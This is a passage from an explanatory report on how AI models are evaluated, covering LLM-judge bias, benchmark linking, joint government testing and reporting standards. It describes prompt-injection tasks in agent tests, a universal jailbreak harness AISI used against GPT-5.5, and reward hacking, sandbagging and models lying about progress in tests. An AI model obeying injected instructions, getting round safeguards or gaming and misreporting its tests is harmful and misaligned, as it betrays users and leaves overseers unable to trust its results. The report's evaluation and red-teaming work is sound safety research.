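The regression places this sum on an underlying scale and converts the result into marks, for example from 1 to 10. A grader that is equally strict with every model should leave their ranking unchanged, but one that favours models from its own family may change it. Researchers can detect such favouritism by adding a term for each combination of grader and model. Other terms show whether the grader gives longer answers higher marks, or whether it consistently disagrees with people on the same questions, which would suggest bias rather than random noise.

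*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on simulated marks for 100 answers. The method showed that the AI grader was stricter than the human grader and, from the same kind of data, that one model was better than the other. Because the data were simulated, these results show that the method can detect bias but don't measure how biased real graders are. A later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also covers ways to reduce the biases.

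Evaluators can correct an AI grader's score if people have marked some of the same answers. Suppose the grader passes 60% of 1,000 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 57–63%. People then check a random 100 of them and find that the grader wrongly passed ten and wrongly failed two. The 60% pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 52%. The margin of error grows from 3 points to about 7 because the correction depends on only 100 answers, but the narrower original interval was centered on a pass rate that was too high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software for this type of correction, known as prediction-powered inference, and warns that most evaluators still calculate statistics from the raw grades.

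### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks saturate quickly, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes them comparable by linking 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. If model A beats model B on every test they share, and A scores only 30% on a newer test, B would probably score less than 30% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with funding from Google DeepMind. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

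Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

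Epoch fits all these numbers together and gives each model a 90% credible interval, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which it fixes at 130 and 150. The other models' intervals show the uncertainty in their positions relative to those two.

The formula treats each model as having only one capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is "of course not the case" and that they made the assumption for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, and the median was 0.68 even for benchmarks in different subjects. The index also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

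Some of what the index leaves out is systematic, however. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation in scores. A general factor explained about half of the variation. A second, barely significant factor separated out models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

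The general factor could exist because AI models have a single underlying ability that improves everything they do, or because developers train them separately on many skills at once. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores, but they have different implications for safety. If the skills are separate, a developer could make a model much better at hacking or biology without a large change in the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but an evaluator worried about biological weapons still needs tests of biology.

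### Errors that more data won't reduce

Confidence intervals measure random error, so a narrow one doesn't make a test externally valid. With 10,000 independent multiple-choice questions on microbiology, the margin of error on a score of 70% would be less than one point, but the score could still be a poor guide to the model's usefulness in a laboratory. Generalized accuracy doesn't solve this, because it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and those aren't a random sample of the problems people face in a laboratory. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that an average score on one mathematics benchmark is a poor guide even to scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

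Faulty answer keys cause the same kind of error. The Princeton researchers found mistakes in the marking of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that was confident and correct on a wrongly marked task would lose the mark and look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

A mixed model can help find faults like these. If strong models keep failing a question that should be easy, its estimated difficulty will be unusually high, and someone can check the answer key. But if all the questions test the wrong skill, their difficulty estimates may all look normal.

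## Tests run jointly by government institutes

An evaluator's error bars rarely show how much a score would change if another team ran the same test. Chemists measure this with an inter-laboratory comparison, in which several laboratories analyse samples of one material. If each laboratory gets consistent results but the laboratories disagree with each other, their results depend on choices that the written method leaves open. Since 2024, government institutes in the International Network have run three joint exercises that partly follow this design. The institutes chose the models and tasks to learn about testing, so the disagreements between their results are more informative than the scores.

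### One model in three laboratories

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot joint test in October and November 2024, before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the Network (2024), they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) and general knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU). They used two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

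On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test but at first only 89.9% in Singapore's, although both teams used the same examples. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software picked out its final answer. After they corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A team working alone might never have looked for the fault, because 89.9% is a believable score.

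On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. They measured F1, a score that is higher when answers contain the right words and few others. The British team gave basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team spent time improving its prompt, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The British and American teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times as large. If the capability threshold had been 80, only the American team would have found that the model crossed it.

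Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not. The Network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network published in February 2025. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the main tests. Each institute marked the answers in one to three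 languages, and an AI judge also marked the answers.

On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. They were usually slightly weaker outside English, except on privacy, where the two models' English acceptance rates were about 8 and 14 percentage points below those of the best other language.

The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one test, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human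 marker thought it encouraged the test.

The human marks were uncertain too. Most languages had few markers, and some markers changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Because different institutes marked different languages, a gap between Japanese and Korean, for example, could come from the models or from stricter marking in one country. Vij and colleagues found that when the verdict in another language differed from the English one, the answers also differed in more than 80% of cases. That makes careless marking a less likely explanation, but doesn't show that two institutes would have marked the same answer the same way.

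Translation could also change what a prompt tested. Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was harmless there. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) makes the same point about severe risks, where an answer that gives an attacker little help in one country may be dangerous in another.

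### Agents that handle private data

In July 2025, the Network published an exercise on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, such as email and banking, and two AI judges and human markers assessed the agents' actions.

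In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, the request was harmless, but a tool returned text with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's data to a stranger. The agent had to resist the instruction without refusing the user's request. The other 25 requests were vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

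The larger agent, a closed-weight model, passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. These rates are far below those in the language exercise, but an agent could fail a task either by acting unsafely or by being unable to do it. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out.

The AI judges disagreed with people on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. A judge could still get the overall pass rate right. The table uses the Japanese team's check of one agent's results in English.

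| Type of task | Number of tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Vague or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge was too lenient on harmful requests and too strict on hidden instructions, so its errors cancelled out in the totals. Comparing only the totals would have made the judge look perfect, although it must have disagreed with people on at least 30 tasks.

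Human markers also differed, putting the larger agent's pass rate in English at 57.1% in Canada's analysis, 59.5% in Korea's and 60% in France's. That gap is only four or five tasks, and it may come from unclear cases, which some markers forced into a pass or fail and others marked "not applicable".

Differences between languages were sometimes much larger. On the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, one agent passed all 13 in Kiswahili, but neither agent passed more than three in Japanese. Other institutes had checked only the English marks, so this difference could have come from the agents, the translations or the marking. Korea's institute compared its marks for 239 English answers with those for the same tasks in Korean. The agent passed only in English in 50 cases and only in Korean in nine. The institute noticed that the agents asked for confirmation more often in English and went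 straight ahead more often in Korean, which suggests that at least some of the gap was real.

Tests for agents are harder to translate than tests for chatbots because the agents' tools contain text too. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail, which can make the agent look safer than it is. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it, and the smaller agent did better on leaks than it had in English. Canada's team thought the agents were simply worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

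### Settings and misread transcripts

The UK led the cybersecurity part of the exercise. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on the hacking challenges in Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each team tested different changes to the settings. This design measures the effect of a setting better than the effect of which team runs the test.

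Most changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, and when the teams removed the tool for running Python, the models ran Python in other ways. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and about 10% on Cybench.

Model E ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but raising the token limit didn't help. In more than half of all its attempts, it repeated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts.

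Faults in the test caused other failures. One prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which ruined four out of ten attempts. Another task needed a download that the agents couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues thought more capable models could have worked around most of these faults, but faults that affect one model more often than another can still distort a comparison.

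The report also contains a mistake. Its detailed results show that Model E got worse as the temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed, but its closing recommendations swap the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the swap, so anyone who relied on it would take the most care over temperature with Model F instead of Model E.

### British and American tests

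The British and American institutes also worked as a pair in late 2024, testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own Claude tests, so MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) was more accurate in describing them as parallel than the institutes were in calling the work joint. The cyber results below come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* for Claude and from a report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) for o1.

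| Model | Institute and tasks | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US, 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US, 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK, "apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | UK, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |

Claude was one task behind the best comparison model in the American test and ahead of it in the British one. The o1 model was well ahead in the American test, but level or behind in the British ones. The institutes used different tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from differences between the teams. The institutes could have checked by both running some of the same tasks, since 15 of the 47 British challenges were public.

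Separate tests cover a wider range of attacks. Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards, and the British team used privately developed jailbreaks as well as public ones. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a weakness than either alone.

The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so the institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from errors. The institutes warned that their error bars didn't include the effect of agent design, and that the results weren't a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

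By July 2026, the two institutes were publishing a single set of results. They tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and released their findings a week after its launch, before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. The most capable American models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

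Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall ability from ExploitBench alone. A single set of results is easier for governments to use than two that disagree. But without separate figures from each institute, readers can't see how much the scores depend on who ran the test.

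### From "safety" to "measurement"

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The United States was the network's first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities: synthetic content risks, foundation model testing, and risk assessments for advanced AI.

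In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name and the UK became its coordinator. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the science of measurement had to keep pace with AI. The British minister for AI also said that trust was necessary and the foundation of progress.

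Another explanation is that "measurement" is politically easier than "safety". The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* presented the Network as part of the same trend. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) supports this explanation, since it states that the United States participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims can support better measurement without agreeing that AI needs stricter rules.

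The Network was already doing this kind of work, which supports the scientific explanation. The pilot's organisers chose two benchmarks they thought were saturated because they wanted to study the process of testing. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an account of the agent exercise from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise gives the main aim as better methods rather than a ranking of models.

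Both explanations are probably partly right. In February 2026, the members published eight areas of agreement, several of which match problems from the exercises. AISI's account asks evaluators to:

- set a clear objective before designing the test;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in expected use;
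- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- include estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members didn't agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm. This is a large gap for a group that began with risk assessment as one of its three priorities.

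### The consortium proposed in 2023

Before the Network existed, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a different kind of body, made up of AI developers and third-party evaluators, to act as an intermediary between them and regulators. The proposal listed only six outside organisations that evaluated frontier models for societal-scale risks. The consortium's aims included making evaluators more independent, dividing their work better and removing bad incentives. For example, a developer that can choose its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one.

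The Network does some of what the consortium was meant to do, but its members are governments.

| Proposed in 2023 | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers and evaluators as members | Government members, with companies and civil society groups at some meetings |
| Shared knowledge | Joint exercises, agreed practices and shared software |
| Priorities for the whole field | Advice on priorities, and division of work within single exercises |
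| Delegation to accredited evaluators | Guidance for evaluators, but no Network accreditation scheme |
| A coordinated response to dangerous results | No published Network procedure |

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, on priorities, France's institute recommends first identifying which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The same page announces the Network's first best-practice document, which is for third-party evaluators.

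Government institutes are more independent of developers than a consortium that included developers would have been, but they have no shared plan for responding to an alarming result. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 made no recommendation about the model's release, and Moonshot AI later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, so there may have been little reason to object. If it had matched them, the British and American governments would have had only a few days to agree on a response before anyone could download the model.

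## Written protocols and reporting standards

In the International Network's first joint exercise, two teams at first got different scores for the same model on the same mathematics test because they had set it up differently. A written protocol specifies the setup before a test begins. A reporting standard lists what evaluators should publish afterwards so that readers can judge the result. Since 2025, governments, researchers and a leading developer have written voluntary protocols and reporting standards.

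### The Network's protocol, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests that someone else has built.

Evaluators begin with the reason for the test, such as comparing several models or judging how much one could help hackers. They then define the construct, which is the ability they want to measure. It should be specific, such as finding the mistake in a written laboratory procedure, rather than being "good at biology." Evaluators should also separate abilities that could be mistaken for each other. If the procedures came as photographs, a model might fail only because it was bad at reading images.

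The next step is to choose a benchmark. The Network wants evaluators to read some of the questions and work out whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it. Without human scores for comparison, nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. Automatic marking can draw evaluators towards measuring abilities that a computer can score. The Network therefore treats automation as a separate decision and asks evaluators to compare automatic marks with human ones on a sample of answers.

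The protocol covers the questions, prompts, settings and scoring. Evaluators should score every model's answers the same way. Whether every model should also get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation, since a prompt that suits one model may lead another to perform below its ability.

For elicitation, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This prevents them from tuning on the questions they report, but it leaves few questions for the final score when the benchmark is small. If an evaluator keeps 25 of 100 independent questions for the final score and the model gets 70% of them right, the margin of error is about 18 points, compared with 9 points for all 100. The result is also harder to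 compare with published scores for the full benchmark. The Network accepts that large benchmarks don't need the usual proportions. With 1,000 questions, for example, an evaluator could tune on 100 and keep 900.

Before the full run, evaluators should try the test on a few questions. They should keep complete logs, including those of any AI grader, and label each run as debugging, development or final. Without those labels, someone could later present a lucky debugging run as the result. The logs should also name the company that hosted the model. The same model may perform differently on two hosts, for example because one stores its parameters less precisely to save memory.

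The last step is debugging, in which evaluators read transcripts and look for faults such as reward hacking, unwanted refusals and badly hosted models. The Network suggests detecting bad hosting by comparing the model's results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores. Such a small set will reveal only severe faults. If poor hosting cut a model's true score from 80% to 60%, the model would still have about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of five questions right.

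The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister write down and approve their experiments before they get access to the model. The steps in the main text don't mention preregistration, although it would do more than most of them to stop evaluators from changing the rules after seeing the scores.

### What the guide leaves out

The guide doesn't cover agents, safeguards, propensity, human uplift studies or assessments that need subject experts. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. An evaluator who followed every step could learn how well a model answers questions about viruses, but not whether its safeguards work or whether it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

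The largest gap is in guidance on interpretation, because that is the step where evaluators turn a score into a claim about risk. In February 2026 the Network's members had not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models, so they would have struggled to write a common guide to interpreting results.

Other documents cover some of the missing subjects. The Network refers evaluators of agents to an example protocol by METR, and those planning uplift studies to guidance from RAND, an American research organisation. UK AISI expects the Network's next best practices to concentrate on agents. NIST opened a draft on uplift to public comment from 24 November to 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that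 want to build their own tests. Propensity, a model's tendency to act badly unasked, has received less attention, even though it is one of the main things safety researchers want to know about.

### NIST AI 800-2 and its critics

The Network based its guide largely on NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft by CAISI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and for third-party evaluators. Its first two parts cover choosing and running benchmarks. The third covers analysing and reporting results, including some of what the Network left out. CAISI recommends that evaluators report their uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

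CAISI accepted comments until 31 March. The Princeton researchers who had found that reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy objected in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* that a single accuracy score hides unreliability. They proposed measuring four other things: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, and can predict its own failures, and how much damage its failures do. In their tests, agents often handled technical problems such as tool timeouts well, but could fail when someone reworded the request.

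An agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts has a 17% chance of completing five independent jobs in a row. The Princeton researchers want to require evaluators to run every task several times, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. How much consistency matters depends on the claim being tested. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to work every time, but a criminal who can keep trying may need only one success. For a claim about misuse, an evaluator with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on longer attempts or better elicitation rather than repeated runs.

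The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, and 17 other organisations argue in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that even a well-run test can miss the most serious harms if its designers never considered discrimination when choosing what to measure. For example, a precise and repeatable test of how well a model summarises property listings wouldn't show whether the model recommends different areas to black and white buyers with the same budget. NFHA had previously tested language models for this kind of racial steering.

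The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to identical requests from people in different groups, and for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group. They also wanted human review, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. NFHA's manual checks had caught invented facts and faulty prompts that its automated scoring missed.

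Some of these requests, such as monitoring after release, are outside the scope of a guide to automated benchmarks, and voluntary guidelines can't require anything. But tests for disparate treatment would fit easily. An evaluator can change only the buyer's race in a prompt, run both versions many times, and have a program compare the recommendations.

NIST said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it doesn't appear to have replied to them or issued a final version. The Network was still citing the January draft in July. Its guide refers evaluators of agents to the Princeton group's research, but it too tells them to balance the number of runs against their budget.

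### A developer's rules for its evaluators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a playbook for third-party evaluators that distinguishes three kinds of claim. For a claim about the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, and explain why that set-up is realistic. To show that one model outperforms another, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. To show that safeguards work, they should mount the strongest attack available to a specified type of attacker.

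AISI used such an attack in its test of GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it active across turns. The attack got harmful answers to all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Evaluators who had only typed in clever prompts might have overestimated the safeguards.

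OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. It cites METR's correction of GPT-5.4's time horizon to account for reward hacking as an example of why readers need this information. The playbook doesn't settle how to test propensity, and OpenAI notes that a better harness may also change the unintended behaviour that evaluators should look for.

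OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, and it presumably knows better than its competitors how to make a model work well in Codex. Evaluators could reduce this advantage by running every model in several companies' harnesses, which OpenAI's rules allow. OpenAI also correctly warns that giving attackers too large a budget can exaggerate a weakness, but a developer could use the same argument to dismiss an embarrassing jailbreak, so evaluators should choose the budget before testing starts.

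There are also good reasons for a developer to write such rules. OpenAI knows which settings its models need, and an evaluator who doesn't know them may underestimate a dangerous ability. Much of the advice also makes OpenAI's models look more dangerous, since better elicitation can push a model over a capability threshold. This isn't entirely against OpenAI's interests, because high scores are also good advertising. Evaluators can check the technical advice by running a test with and without a recommended setting. They can't check advice about what to publish in a similar way, so it would be better for someone other than the developer to decide what evaluators publish.

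### STREAM and the four documents compared

STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They compare it to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials.

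STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated grading. Besides the methods and scores, developers should report how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. The criteria assess the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for an honest and complete description of a bad test.

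The table compares the main requirements of STREAM with those of the other three documents.

| | Network guide | NIST AI 800-2 draft | OpenAI playbook | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Existing automated tests of models | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Outside tests of abilities and safeguards | Chemical and biological benchmarks |
| Purpose | State the objective and construct | State the objective | State which kind of claim the test supports | State the threat, and which results would rule the ability in or out |
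| Elicitation | Separate tuning from testing and record the settings tried | Document the protocol's settings | Match the harness and budget to the claim | Describe the methods, model version and active safeguards |
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Report a statistical analysis | Not among the listed details | Report uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Conclusions | Not covered | Make only qualified claims | Explain how well the result supports the claim | State the overall conclusion and what would disprove it |

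Error bars are a surprising omission from OpenAI's list, since comparing two models is one of its three kinds of claim.

### How published reports score

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

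At most 23 criteria applied to any one test. Together, the three reports met 16 criteria in full or in part, but no company met more than 11 on a single test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-reported test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question or fully described the elicitation. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts.

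Some of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably hid the improvement because it was close to saturation.

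Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored them on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which biased that comparison in the model's favor.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The reports came out before the standard, so low scores don't mean that the companies ignored it. But Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers were probably disclosing less.

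A much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps in reporting on AI in general. It used software to examine about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It checked each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt and temperature. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. Where developers and third parties had both reported a result, the third parties had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

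The audit also found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures depend on a database that volunteers help to fill, so a setting missing from it may sometimes be in the original paper. Even so, most readers of a published score have no second measurement to compare it with and lack the information they would need to make one.

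### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing everything would make tests easy to repeat, but some tests contain information about making weapons, and attackers can try published jailbreaks. Even harmless questions can become less useful as tests once they are published, because developers may train models on them.

Canada's AI safety institute argues for publishing as much as possible and withholding only certain kinds of material. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists what evaluators should always disclose: the purpose of the test, the methods, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest, such as being paid by the developer.

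Under the Canadian proposal, the amount of detail disclosed depends on the audience. The public would get a general description of a dangerous dataset and perhaps some invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more of the sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer would get a full account of any weakness it needs to fix. For a jailbreak, the public might learn how often it worked and how much effort it took, but not its wording.

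McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer withholding sensitive details from its report show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Under STREAM, the developer then gets credit for the missing details. Readers still have to trust the independent body, but that is better than having only the developer's word, especially if the body has repeated some of the tests.

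To deal with contamination, Canada's institute recommends publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest secret. If evaluators divide the questions at random, a model that hasn't seen the public ones should do about equally well on both sets. If each set has 100 questions and a model scores 80% on the public set and 60% on the secret one, the 20-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 12 points, so the model has probably trained on the public questions or similar ones. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

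Nobody has settled how many questions to withhold. ISED notes that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, which could also raise scores on the secret set and narrow the gap between the two sets' scores. It therefore expects that evaluators will have to withhold a large proportion. Withholding questions makes it harder for outsiders to find broken ones, but readers of Anthropic's report would have learned much more about its 33 questions from even one published example.

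### Choosing what to test first

Few evaluators have the time and money to follow all of this advice, and the Network does not say which steps should come first. INESIA, the French institute, suggests ordering them according to the decision at stake. UK AISI explains that evaluators can then start with quick tests and continue only if they find something worth a closer look.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for an uplift study on biological weapons. It could first give the model a set of virology questions. The government might postpone the study if the model does worse than beginners, but the study becomes urgent if the model does better than experts. If the government would pay for the study whatever the score, it should skip the questions and start recruiting participants.

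A quick test can also give false reassurance if it uses a small token budget or a poor harness. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance what score, after how much elicitation, is low enough to stop testing. Developers face the same choice when they conclude that a model is safe to release, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored gave concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

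## What models do while they are being tested

AISI researchers have pointed out that two models can pass the same share of tasks even though one often does damage along the way or lies about its progress. Pass rates show what a model achieved but not how. To find out how, evaluators read the transcript, a record of the run that contains the instructions, the model's answers, the commands it ran and the output from its tools. If the developer gives access, the transcript also contains the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. AISI's tests generate thousands of transcripts, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

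### Searching transcripts

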